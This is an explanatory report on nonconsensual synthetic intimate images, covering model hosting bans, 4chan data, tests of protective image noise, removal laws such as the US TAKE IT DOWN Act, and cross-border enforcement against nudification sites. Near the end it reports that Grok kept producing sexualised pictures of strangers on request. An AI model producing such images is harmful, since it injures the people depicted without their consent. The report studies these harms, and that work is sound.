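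Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the banned models, so users had time to copy more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Users had already begun organising to save copies, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some copies stayed available for almost five months despite several requests to remove them.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count by Hawkins and colleagues since the ban, so any before-and-after comparison is a rough estimate. Users were uploading almost 2,400 such models a month by December 2024. At that pace, Civitai would have had about 45,000 by the time of the ban. If it then removed them all and 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, the total on the two sites fell by almost 90%.

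However, the models that survived may be the ones people most wanted, and copies also went to other sites. *From Celebrities to Anyone* traced model links that 4chan users posted in early 2026. Of 1,451 sexual variants, 98.7% were on a single archive site, which keeps copies of models that other sites have removed. Civitai or Hugging Face had deleted 63% of the archive's models at least once, and all of these could still be downloaded. A ban therefore makes such models harder to come across but does not destroy them. Civitai might have limited the copying if it had removed the files on the day it announced the ban.

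In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with synthetic intimate images and found over 29,000 models. The words included "realistic" and "girl", and many of the models may depict invented adults, so this does not mean that the ban failed.

### Whom people target on 4chan

To see how people use these models, the 4chan researchers collected 80,366 posts from the request board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Software picked out the sexual pictures, then separated AI-made ones from real photographs. Another program looked for real photographs in which AI had changed only the clothed parts. The researchers counted every video as synthetic after finding that more than 98% of the 200 they checked were. They identified 24,105 synthetic intimate images, 8,203 of them videos.

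Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies, and the researchers describe this as a shift towards ordinary people. Part of the gap arises because much of the earlier research studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The software used to recognise celebrities was right 88% of the time in a test on 100 pictures. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%.

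The requests are better evidence of what users want. Of 16,876 requests, 74.75% named or showed someone who was not a celebrity. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found that requests on the same board mostly concerned private individuals.

The researchers used commercial detection software to estimate which model had made each image. The software attributed 42.4% of the fully AI-made still pictures to Stable Diffusion and its XL version, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. These attributions are guesses. The researchers left out photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the software often mistook them for real ones.

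The XL model accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity pictures but 18.2% of the others. The researchers attribute this to the many XL variants made for particular celebrities. Of the sexual variants linked on the board that depicted a particular person, 98.6% depicted famous women. Civitai's ban on models of real people therefore mainly protects actresses and singers. To protect the student, a site would also have to remove variants that contain nothing about any particular person but turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual picture.

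### Adding noise to a photograph

People can also try to protect their photographs before posting them. Many nudification tools use inpainting, in which someone marks part of a photograph and the model redraws that part to match the rest. Several research groups have developed software that adds faint noise to a photograph. The noise is barely visible, but it disrupts an image model's calculations when it processes the picture, so a later edit should come out spoiled.

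Earlier tests of protective noise used harmless edits, such as a new background, and measured how much the noise changed the result pixel by pixel. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested whether the noise stops nudification. To avoid making fakes of real people, they generated 648 pictures of clothed adults, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. They protected the pictures with four published methods, then used a Stable Diffusion model to try to undress the people in them.

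Their main score is 1 minus the average of two checks. A detector gives 1 if it finds any nude body part and 0 otherwise, and a second program measures how much skin is exposed, from 0 to 1. A fake with a detected nude body part and a skin score of 0.6 would therefore get 1 − (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2, and a picture with no nudity and no exposed skin would get 1.

Each method has to assume which part of the picture an abuser will edit. The table compares results when that assumption is correct with results when the edit covers a slightly larger area, as ordinary editing software often does by default.

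| Protection | Score when the guess is exactly right | Score when the edited area is 7 pixels wider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when the edited area exactly matched the one guessed in advance. In pictures 512 pixels across, its score fell to 0.46 when the edited area was 15 pixels wider than guessed, and to 0.28 at 31 pixels. Qiwei and colleagues conclude that every method collapses under realistic conditions. That is slightly too strong, because AdvPaint still did far better than no protection at 7 pixels. But a woman posting a photograph cannot know which area a stranger will mark for editing. Two of the other methods scored worse than no protection even when the guess was correct, and DiffVax left clearly visible noise.

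AdvPaint, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did make the face in the fake much less like the original. A face-recognition program's similarity score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 when the guess was exact. This could protect a woman from strangers who come across the picture, but less so in a group chat where the classmate names her. People may also still recognise a face that the software fails to match.

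The test favoured the defenders in one respect, because they had designed their methods for the same older Stable Diffusion model that the researchers used in the attack. Commercial nudification tools may run on other models. Earlier research found that compressing, cropping or resizing a picture can defeat this kind of noise. Social networks routinely compress uploads, so the protection might be gone before an abuser sees the photograph.

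Even a perfect version would do little for someone whose photographs are already public. An abuser needs only one clear picture and can choose an old one. If the student has 50 photographs on her profile and friends have posted 30 more, protecting her 50 still leaves him the other 30 and any copies people saved earlier. Only someone with few pictures online, such as a child whose parents have not yet posted any, could gain much.

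### Old models and new costs

Nobody can withdraw the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The Stable Diffusion models used to make many of the 4chan pictures belong to families first released in 2022 and 2023. Safeguards on a model released today do not affect those models, and a developer who adds safeguards may lose users to one who does not.

But abusers also adopt better models quickly. The image model Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44.3% of its new LoRA variants on Civitai depicted real people. If developers had built strong resistance into Flux, those users would have had to stay with older models or work much harder. Video is improving especially fast, so safeguards on the next generation of video models could still limit how realistic the fakes become.

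Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles matter because many abusers are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated copies from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate, unlike someone looking for a pirated film, has no legal version to buy. He may give up or go to a nudification website.

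The 4chan data support the claim that skill still matters. The models were free and users shared guides to running them, yet people posted about 410 requests a day for someone else to make the pictures. The researchers could match only 22.6% of the requests to a result, although their face-matching software probably missed some. A fifth of all the synthetic images came from 61 named accounts, one of which posted 780. Some of these users also taught others. Making models harder to retrain and hosting them under stricter rules would create more work for people like them, and many of the requesters depend on them.

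The same obstacles would deter a commercial operator much less, because he can spread the cost over many customers. Suppose that restoring a model's ability to draw nudity cost $10,000 instead of $10. A hobbyist would probably stop, but an operator with 100,000 paying customers could recover the cost by charging each 10 cents more. If most abusers use such services, making open-weight models harder to modify would protect the student only if it cost the operator far more than $10,000, or if hosting and payment companies also dropped him.

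## Does a removal duty in one country help victims in another?

Some people will still make and post synthetic intimate images however well developers protect their models. A removal duty is a law that requires platforms to take down a reported intimate image within a set time. The student's country has no such law, but the platform that holds her picture may be based in a country that does. The United States matters most because many of the largest platforms are American. Its removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026.

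### What the American law asks of a victim and a platform

Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a request goes through five steps:

1. The person in the picture, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a request. Her face or another recognisable feature, such as a birthmark, must appear with the picture.
2. The request contains a signature, enough information to find the picture, contact details, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual.
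3. The platform removes the picture as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after receiving a valid request.
4. Within the same 48 hours, it makes reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
5. If it fails, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

The student doesn't need a police report, a lawyer or proof that the picture is fake. An electronic signature is enough. A helpline worker can also file for her, which StopNCII does not allow.

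The duty to find copies is narrow. A resized or cropped copy is not strictly identical, and the Act does not define "reasonable efforts". The Act also does not require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent new uploads of the same content, although IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators on small, independently run social networks, writes in *Take It Down Act 2025 (USA)* that it does. The FTC only recommends hashing for this purpose in its guidance for businesses, so a copy posted a month later may need a new request.

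The Act also does not cover some pictures that many victims need removed. It takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which requires nudity, sexual fluids or a sexual act. A fake of the student in a bikini, or fully dressed and embracing a man, does not qualify.

The 48 hours start only when removal is requested. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of copyright notices, cites findings that online information often reaches most of its audience within 30 hours. If the classmate posts the picture on Friday evening and the student reports it on Saturday morning, the platform can lawfully leave it up until Monday morning, by which time most of its audience may already have seen it.

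### Britain and India

The British government announced in February 2026 that it would write the same 48-hour limit into law through a crime bill, and that victims should have to report a picture only once. India has a shorter limit. Its 2021 information technology rules gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to act on deepfake or altered images, as Gamage and colleagues note, and a February 2026 amendment cut this to two hours.

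| | United States | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 48 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours, previously 24 |
| Pictures | Nude or sexual | Intimate images | Nude or sexual, and altered images that impersonate someone |
| What the platform must do | Remove | Remove | Remove or disable access |
| Consequence of failure | Up to $53,088 per violation | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or blocking in Britain | Loss of legal protection for what users post |

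India's rule would help many women whom the American Act leaves out, because an altered picture can qualify even if it shows no nudity. But its two-hour deadline gives moderators little time to check a complaint, and a small forum may have nobody available to read it in time.

In Quebec, a person who ignores a court order to take down an intimate image faces a fine or prison, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. A victim there needs a court order before the penalty can apply. CIPPIC also says that European data protection law treats a picture of someone as that person's data, no matter who made it. This suits synthetic images better than copyright does.

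### May a victim abroad file a request?

The text of the Act allows victims in other countries to request removal. Congress defined who may ask by whether the person appears in the picture, with no test of citizenship or residence. The FTC adds that victims do not need an account with the platform to be protected.

It is less certain that anyone would punish a platform for ignoring a victim in Dhaka. The Act gives victims no right to sue the platform, so she depends on the FTC, which has the same jurisdiction here as in its other work. Since 2006, the agency's founding law has let it act on foreign commerce when the conduct causes foreseeable injury in the United States or when important parts of the conduct take place there. The second condition seems to apply if a company in California ignores her request, because the company made that decision in the United States. Neither condition clearly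 applies if a forum run from Belize ignores the same request, although the FTC might act against that forum on behalf of American victims.

Platforms' reporting forms are a more immediate obstacle. Indicator reviewed the reporting options of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found some way to report synthetic intimate images on all except Apple's App Store. On five, it found no form that people could use without logging in, though two of those companies said they would offer one from 19 May. Instagram's in-app menu mentioned a detailed report for intimate images "in the US".

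That note may be there only to inform Americans about an additional form. Indicator did not test whether people elsewhere can use the form, and Instagram's ordinary reporting options remain open to everyone. But the wording could easily lead a woman in Lagos to believe she has no right to use the form.

Under the Act, the 48 hours begin only when a victim uses the platform's own process, so emailing a general support address may not be enough. If the process turned away people abroad, the student's best complaint to the FTC would be that the platform had not set up the process the Act requires.

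The Act may help victims abroad because platforms would probably find it cheaper to handle every request the same way. To ignore foreign requests, a platform would have to work out where each victim lives, which the Act does not require her to state.

### Deleted everywhere or hidden in one country

A platform can delete a picture for everyone or hide it from visitors in one country. The Act requires platforms to "remove" the picture, and a picture hidden only from Americans is still on the platform. A later clause protects companies from liability for "disabling of access to, or removal of" material, so Congress recognised the difference and chose removal for the duty itself. This is a strong argument for worldwide deletion, but a company could reply that an American law governs only what it shows to Americans.

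In practice, the company's own rules may matter more. Platforms generally delete a post for everyone if it breaks their rules, and often hide it in one country if it breaks only that country's law. X has been able to withhold posts by country since 2012. Large platforms ban intimate images shared without consent, so once a moderator accepts the student's complaint, the rules require deletion everywhere. The American deadline helps her by making the company review her complaint in time.

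India's rule allows platforms to "disable access", so a platform may comply by hiding the picture only in India. A woman from Kerala whose brothers work in Dubai would gain little if they could still see it there. British online safety duties mostly concern how a service works for people in Britain, so a platform could likewise hide the picture only there.

Courts have taken different approaches to worldwide orders. In 2019, the European Union's highest court held that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, in a case an Austrian politician brought over insulting Facebook posts. That year, the Delhi High Court ordered platforms to remove copies of a defamatory video worldwide if they had been uploaded from India, but only to block them in India if they had been uploaded from abroad. Under the Delhi court's approach, the student would get worldwide removal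 if the uploader was a classmate in her own country, but only local blocking if it was a stranger overseas.

### How platforms responded before the duty

The clearest test of whether a legal duty changes a platform's behaviour is *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, a 2024 experiment on X by Li, Zhang and colleagues. To avoid using a real victim's picture, they generated nude images of five invented people and posted 50 of them from ten new accounts. Posing as the people depicted, they reported 25 images as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity, then tracked for three weeks whether the posts were removed.

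| Type of report | Images removed | Time | What happened to the five posting accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | 25 of 25 | Within 25 hours | Temporary suspension |
| Non-consensual nudity | 0 of 25 | Still up after three weeks | Nothing |

If X had been removing the images in more than about 11% of such nudity reports, it would have been very unlikely to leave all 25 up. The result is less certain than that because the 25 images came from only five accounts, which X may have treated alike. The people shown were also fictional, and few users saw the posts. X allows consensual nudity, so a moderator looking at an unknown adult could not tell whether anyone had objected. None of this explains why X did not respond to the reports at all.

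Qiwei Li, who led the study, concluded in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026) that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The audit supports this for a large American company. The group's companion study shows that legal pressure can be much weaker elsewhere.

For that study, Li and colleagues took 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images from Lumen, a database of removal requests at Harvard. They checked the 70,502 web addresses in the notices repeatedly for about two months. Only 4% were gone from the websites within 48 hours, and more than half could still be opened after 60 days. Google removed the addresses from its search results only slightly faster.

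The two studies are consistent if the law works mainly on companies that it can punish. X is a large company with offices and revenue in the United States. The notices in the second study went to many smaller sites, and Li and colleagues point out that copyright threats have little effect on sites hosted abroad. Most of the notices came from performers protecting paid work, so results may differ for private victims. The method may also have missed some removals, since a site that deleted a picture but kept the page at the same address would look as if it had done nothing.

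Copyright notices can also reveal a victim's identity to the person who posted the picture. She must give her legal name and address, and the platform passes these details on to the poster, who may be a stranger who found her photograph online and didn't know who she was.

Messaging services respond unevenly to copyright notices too. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of pirated video on Telegram, found that Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of reported posts for publishers who wanted detailed reports and 12.7% for those who wanted only a list of links. These figures leave out channels where Telegram had confirmed a removal, so its overall record was probably better. The study did not cover intimate images, but a victim with one complaint is unlikely to get more attention than a media company.

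Nobody seems to have repeated the X audit since the duty began, and nobody seems to have run one from outside the rich countries. Researchers could file identical requests from Detroit and Dhaka, in English and in Bangla, and compare the results. So far, the evidence since May 2026 covers only the reporting forms. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms further down the search results.

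### The first months of enforcement

The FTC opened a complaint site when the duty took effect. The site accepts complaints about ignored requests and about platforms with no removal process, according to the FTC's (2026) announcement. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. The agency's chairman had already written to the heads of twelve companies to remind them of their obligations.

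The FTC then warned 12 nudification websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026). In its template letter, the FTC mentions the lack of a way to request removal but says the letter is not a formal finding of a violation. The Act suits such websites poorly because it applies to sites that mainly host users' content or regularly publish intimate images without consent, for instance in a public gallery. A site that sends a fake only to the customer who ordered it has published nothing a victim could ask it to remove.

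Federal prosecutors have gone further than the FTC, but their actions have been against people who published images. By mid-June, the Department of Justice had announced its first conviction under the Act and another criminal case, and had obtained a warrant to seize two web domains that published synthetic intimate images, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026).

The law firm Orrick published an alert that month titled *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online: Take It Down Act Enforcement In Full Swing* (2026), which overstates enforcement against platforms. No FTC lawsuit under the removal duty seems to be public. In September the agency was still explaining to victims *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received, how many came from abroad or how many ended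 in removal.

### Will platforms remove too much?

Critics of the Act worry that it will lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and legal protection for mistaken removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She expects false reports against trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech that the American government dislikes.

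The Act's text partly supports this. The criminal part excludes pictures that are a matter of public concern or that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, but the removal part has neither exclusion. The removal part also has no procedure for the uploader to object and no specific penalty for a false request, whereas American copyright law has an objection procedure and penalizes knowingly false claims. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, similarly argues that the removal system may reach more content than the crime does.

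A false report against political speech should be the easiest to reject, because a moderator can see that a video of a speech contains no nudity. The Act protects a company only when it removes material in good faith and the facts make unlawful publication "apparent". It is harder to reject a false report from a stalker who impersonates a sex worker and reports the pictures she sells. The moderator sees real nudity and a signed statement, and has 48 hours to decide.

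How a company responds to a removal request depends on how likely a penalty is. Suppose the company considers only money, wrongly deleting a lawful post costs it $5 in lost goodwill, and the penalty for ignoring a genuine request, if the FTC imposes one, is $53,088. If the company thinks a request has probability p of being genuine, and the FTC penalises a share c of ignored genuine requests, deleting is cheaper than ignoring the request when p × c × 53,088 exceeds (1 − p) × 5.

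| Share of ignored genuine requests that the FTC penalises | The company deletes if the request is at least this likely to be genuine |
|---|---|
| All | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

The $5 is invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and their users. But the calculation shows that the critics' fear and the victims' fear both depend on the same unknown number, the likelihood of enforcement. A company would delete almost anything reported if enforcement were certain, and would ignore requests that are probably genuine if it were very rare. If the FTC gives priority to Americans, a platform could delete too much in response to American requests and too little in response to those from Bangladesh.

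Pfefferkorn also expects politics to affect enforcement, and thinks companies close to the administration, particularly X, will face few consequences. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. If Pfefferkorn is right, X, the platform in the 2024 audit, has the least reason to change.

Supporters of the law point to the audit, which showed what happened when X had no legal duty to act, and to the years victims had waited for a federal remedy. Meta supported the law and says it had complied for several months before the deadline.

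An objection procedure would address much of the criticism, but copying the one in American copyright law would create a new problem. Under that procedure, a platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court, so a victim abroad would need an American lawyer to keep her own picture down. A better design might keep the picture hidden while a reviewer asks the uploader for evidence of consent. The platform would then have to store the picture, as some removal laws already require. CIPPIC describes a law with a 24-hour removal limit that makes services retain the material for disputes and criminal investigations. The American Act has no such requirement.

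### Services that ignore requests or cannot see the picture

The three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied seemed to take nothing down. A victim may struggle even to find her picture on forum A, which hides its fakes section from unregistered visitors. She may have to join a forum that trades in pictures like hers to get the link that a removal request needs. Ofcom has taken only a first step, sending formal information demands to 4chan and forum B.

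Removal is also harder on decentralised social networks, which consist of many separately owned servers that exchange posts. A picture posted on one server may appear on hundreds of others, and a request to the first does not necessarily remove the copies. Some server owners are volunteers, and IFTAS lists limited resources and unclear jurisdiction among the problems the Act causes for server owners.

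The FTC lists messaging among the services that the Act can cover, and the only types of service the Act explicitly exempts are email and broadband providers. But sharing a picture in a small private group may not count as publishing it, and an encrypted service can usually see the picture only if a group member reports the message from inside the app. The company can then suspend the sender.

Even where a platform obeys the law, victims do most of the work of getting pictures removed. Li told Hindi that survivors still have to search for the pictures, document them, file reports, monitor the results and start again when a picture reappears on another site.

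### One picture in three places

Suppose the student's country has no removal law, and her picture is in a public post on an American social network, in a thread on a forum hosted abroad, and in the original group chat. When she finds out, she, or a helpline worker with her permission, first saves the links, the usernames and a copy of the picture. Then she hashes the picture and tries to get the existing online copies removed.

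At 10 a.m. she fills in the network's form for intimate images. She also reports the post under the network's own rules, because those apply to users everywhere. If the network accepts the request as valid, it has until 10 a.m. on Wednesday to remove the post and any identical copies it knows of. If the post is still up by then, she can complain to the FTC. The complaint takes a few minutes, but the agency does not act as her lawyer and might not take up her case.

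The forum has no form for requesting removal. The victim could send a copyright notice if the classmate made the fake from one of her selfies, but the notice would give her name and address to whoever posted the thread. She therefore uses Google's form for fake sexual images to ask it to remove the page from its search results. The thread would stay online, and the only others she could usefully contact are the companies that supply services to the forum.

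The friend who told her about the picture reports the message in the app and asks the group chat's administrator to delete it. That may stop members who have not opened the chat from seeing the picture, but it does not remove copies that others have already saved. The people with copies include the classmate, who still has the original file, and the student's other classmates, who know who she is.

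## What can authorities do about operators in another country?

The forum that holds the student's picture can ignore her requests, but it would find a state harder to ignore because courts can order companies to hand over records and police can arrest the person who runs a site. Those powers normally apply only within the state's own territory, so an authority dealing with a foreign operator needs help from another state or from companies within its jurisdiction. Without that help, it can still try to stop its own residents from reaching the site.

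### Asking another country for evidence

Suppose a stranger started the forum thread and the only clue is an email account with an American company. The student's police can ask for the account's records through mutual legal assistance, the formal system by which one state collects evidence for another:

1. Investigators write a request that sets out the offence, the evidence so far and the records they want.
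2. Their justice ministry checks the request, translates it and sends it to the US Department of Justice.
3. American lawyers check it against American standards. To obtain the content of messages, the request must show probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime.
4. A prosecutor takes it to an American judge, who can issue a warrant.
5. The company hands over the records, which go back through the same offices.

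A 2013 review for President Obama put the average time the United States took to answer another country's formal request for evidence at about ten months. Companies may delete log-in records sooner than that, so police should first ask for them to be preserved, which takes a much shorter request.

Police can also write to the company directly. American law allows companies to give foreign police basic details, such as a phone number or log-in addresses, without an American court order. A reply can come within days or weeks, but the company may refuse, and it cannot normally hand over messages this way. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their police demand messages directly from American companies, but Nigeria and Bangladesh have no such agreements.

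### What the cybercrime treaties cover

Members of the Budapest Convention, including Nigeria, Colombia and Sri Lanka, must keep a contact point open day and night and help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime. Police in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which have not joined, depend on other treaties or on voluntary cooperation.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach more of these countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it gained 72 signatories when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States, home to most of the companies that hold the evidence, did not sign there. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The UN convention on organised crime needed the same number of ratifications and took effect almost three years after it opened for signature. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would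 take effect in mid-2028.

Article 16 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime requires states to criminalise sharing an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. The definition covers a "visual recording" that was private when it was made. A fake made from a public profile picture doesn't record a private moment, so a country that copies the definition word for word may leave out synthetic intimate images. However, the definition also includes the words "made by any means", which support the opposite reading. The article does not cover making an image or threatening to share one, and it lets states require proof that the abuser meant to cause harm.

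For crimes outside its own list, the convention supports evidence-sharing only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. In France, posting a sexual deepfake online carries up to three years, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026), but running a platform for illegal transactions carries up to seven. If fakes fall outside Article 16, the convention could therefore help states pursue a site's operator but not the people who post there.

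### A site that three countries closed together

The clearest success so far came through the Budapest Convention. In June 2026 the United States and France closed a site that had published fake sexual pictures of famous women since 2007. It offered more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people from around the world, and drew nearly four million views a month. OECD's *Administrator of Global Deepfake Porn Site Faces Trial in Paris* (2026) describes the images as AI-generated, but the site opened a decade before the first deepfakes, so many of the older images were presumably ordinary photo edits.

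Italian police first alerted the Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. American investigators interviewed a victim in February, as TechSpot reports, and seized the server. On 5 May they sent its contents to Paris without waiting for a request. French gendarmes arrested a computer specialist in Nice 36 days later and seized €48,521 in cryptocurrency, which prosecutors describe as advertising income. By 12 June the Americans had also taken over the site's two web addresses. The man was due to stand trial on 7 July.

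The Budapest Convention has no offence of intimate image abuse. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* lists the convention's articles that helped in the domain seizure case, including those on computer-related forgery and on preserving and seizing electronic evidence. The case moved faster than the ten-month average partly because the Americans volunteered the evidence.

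The seizure of the web addresses worked everywhere because an American company runs the register of all addresses ending in .com, so an American court order can send every visitor to a police notice. An operator can normally reopen under an address ending that another country controls. Here the police also had the server, the administrator's equipment and the administrator, which makes a return much harder, and nobody seems to have reported one.

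### Twelve web addresses in Manhattan

On 14 September 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan seized the web addresses of 12 more sites that sold or published fakes of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the case began with a complaint from one woman who had found herself on a site. The case relied on a state offence that carries at most a year in jail, which was enough for a court to approve the seizure.

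Prosecutors had charged nobody when the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced the seizures in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). Operators who still have their files can open new sites, and the office promises to watch for them. No count of returning sites appears to be public.

District Attorney Alvin Bragg said his office could act on a complaint "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan" (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Almost every website meets that test. Bragg did not say where the victim must live, and it is untested whether his office would open a case for a student in Dhaka. The June and September seizures mainly concerned famous women and targeted sites that published finished fakes. Neither removed a nudification tool, so the student's classmate could still have made his picture.

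### San Francisco's lawsuit against the tools

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudification websites. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* reports that the defendants were in California, New Mexico, Britain and Estonia. The city found some of the operators by contacting search and payment companies that dealt with the sites (ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*). Some of the companies that register web addresses agreed to help close the sites.

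In the first settlement, which a court approved in May 2025, one company agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The payment is small compared with the industry's revenue.

By February 2026, the suit covered the operators of 22 tools. Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. The city expected default wins against at least three others, which happen when a defendant does not contest the case. A default judgment against a company in Estonia is hard to collect unless an Estonian court enforces it or the company has money in the United States.

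Eleven of the original sites had closed, "at least in California", an increase of only one in eight months. The city's count includes both sites that went offline and sites that only blocked Californians, and the city has not published how many fall into each group. Only the sites that went offline help the student. Chiu has conceded that similar sites could appear, as The Decoder notes, but hopes the legal groundwork will make later cases quicker. The suit may still face a free-speech challenge, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

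Victims can sue too. A federal judge in California has refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). A suit like this needs a defendant with an address and money within the court's reach. xAI has both, but the anonymous owner of a forum in Belize may have neither.

### What Australian and British regulators obtained

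Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has forced nudification services to withdraw from Australia within weeks. On 2 September 2025, it warned a British company whose sites had helped users make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. By 27 November, three of the company's sites had gone offline in Australia. In May 2026, the regulator gave another service 14 days to introduce age checks. That service and two linked ones had withdrawn from Australia by 26 June.

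The services stayed open outside Australia. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* explains that Australians could still open the landing pages but could not log in, and that the services planned to stay out of Australia until they had age checks. The British company's three sites had already returned to Australia under a new owner, with age checks. The regulator relied mainly on rules that protect children from sexual material, so an adult who passes an age check can still use the services on a photograph of another adult. This remedy would not have stopped the student's classmate if he was over 18.

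Ofcom acted against the same British company, according to The Star's *Sites allowing AI-generated child abuse images taken offline in Australia* (2025). It opened a case in May 2025, fined the company that November, again over missing age checks, and closed the case in January 2026. The company is also among those San Francisco expected to defeat by default judgment. It left Australia under pressure from a regulator but apparently did not defend itself in the American court, which suggests that the threat to its Australian business mattered more to it than a distant judgment. Most other nudification sites were still open to British visitors in April 2026.

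| Action | Time taken | Where the effect applied | Did the sites return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's suit | 10 sites gone in 10 months, 11 in 18 months | Worldwide for some, California only for others | Not published |
| Australia's first action | 12 weeks | Australia | Yes, with a new owner and age checks |
| Australia's action of May 2026 | 5 weeks | Australia | Planned, once they have age checks |
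| American and French seizure | 5 weeks from the tip to Paris | Worldwide | None reported |
| Manhattan's seizure | Not published | Worldwide | None reported |

An individual who posts from abroad can be as hard to reach as a company. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* describes a penalty against a man who had told the regulator that its removal notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The case advanced after he travelled there.

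### Banning the tools themselves

Regulators would not have to argue about age checks if supplying a nudification tool were an offence. The British government used its crime bill, now the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to target people who make or supply these tools. In March 2026, the European Parliament and the EU's member governments both backed adding them to the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Act applies to foreign suppliers that offer their systems in the EU, and a company that breaks one of its prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Australia announced plans for a ban in September 2025.

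These bans cover foreign operators in law but are hard to enforce abroad. British police can arrest a supplier in Manchester, but to bring one from Belize they would need extradition, which generally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. A European authority can fine a company that has no European office but may be unable to collect the money. One of the busiest sites has a company registered in England, so Britain could enforce a ban against that company, though the owner could move the registration.

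The indirect effect may be larger. Once a tool is illegal in Britain, a hosting or payment company with British business risks trouble by serving it, and may find it simplest to close the account altogether, which would help the student.

Lawmakers also have to decide which tools the law covers. A ban on tools designed for nudification would miss face-swap apps that merely lack a filter, while a ban on any tool capable of it would include ordinary open-weight models. Requiring reasonable safeguards avoids both problems but is harder to enforce, because regulators have to test each product.

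### Three countries that blocked Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January, while people were using it to make sexualised pictures of strangers. The Philippines followed within days. Indonesia's communications ministry acted under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited material off their systems. Malaysia's regulator acted under the country's communications law. It had already sent X and xAI two notices and judged that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

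The blocks were short. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation feature there. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying that X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent written commitments, but kept the option of blocking Grok again.

Users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. X itself also stayed available. Because the connection is encrypted, an internet provider can see that someone is using X but not whether they are asking the Grok account for a picture, so a government that wants to block only the Grok account needs X's help.

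The concessions are hard to credit to the three governments, because by 14 January X had already restricted the public Grok account worldwide under pressure from Britain, India and others. Malaysia then lifted its block, relying on the company's assurances, four days before the second round of Reuters tests, in which Grok still met most requests for sexualised pictures. Results in Malaysia might have differed, but nobody seems to have published a test from there.

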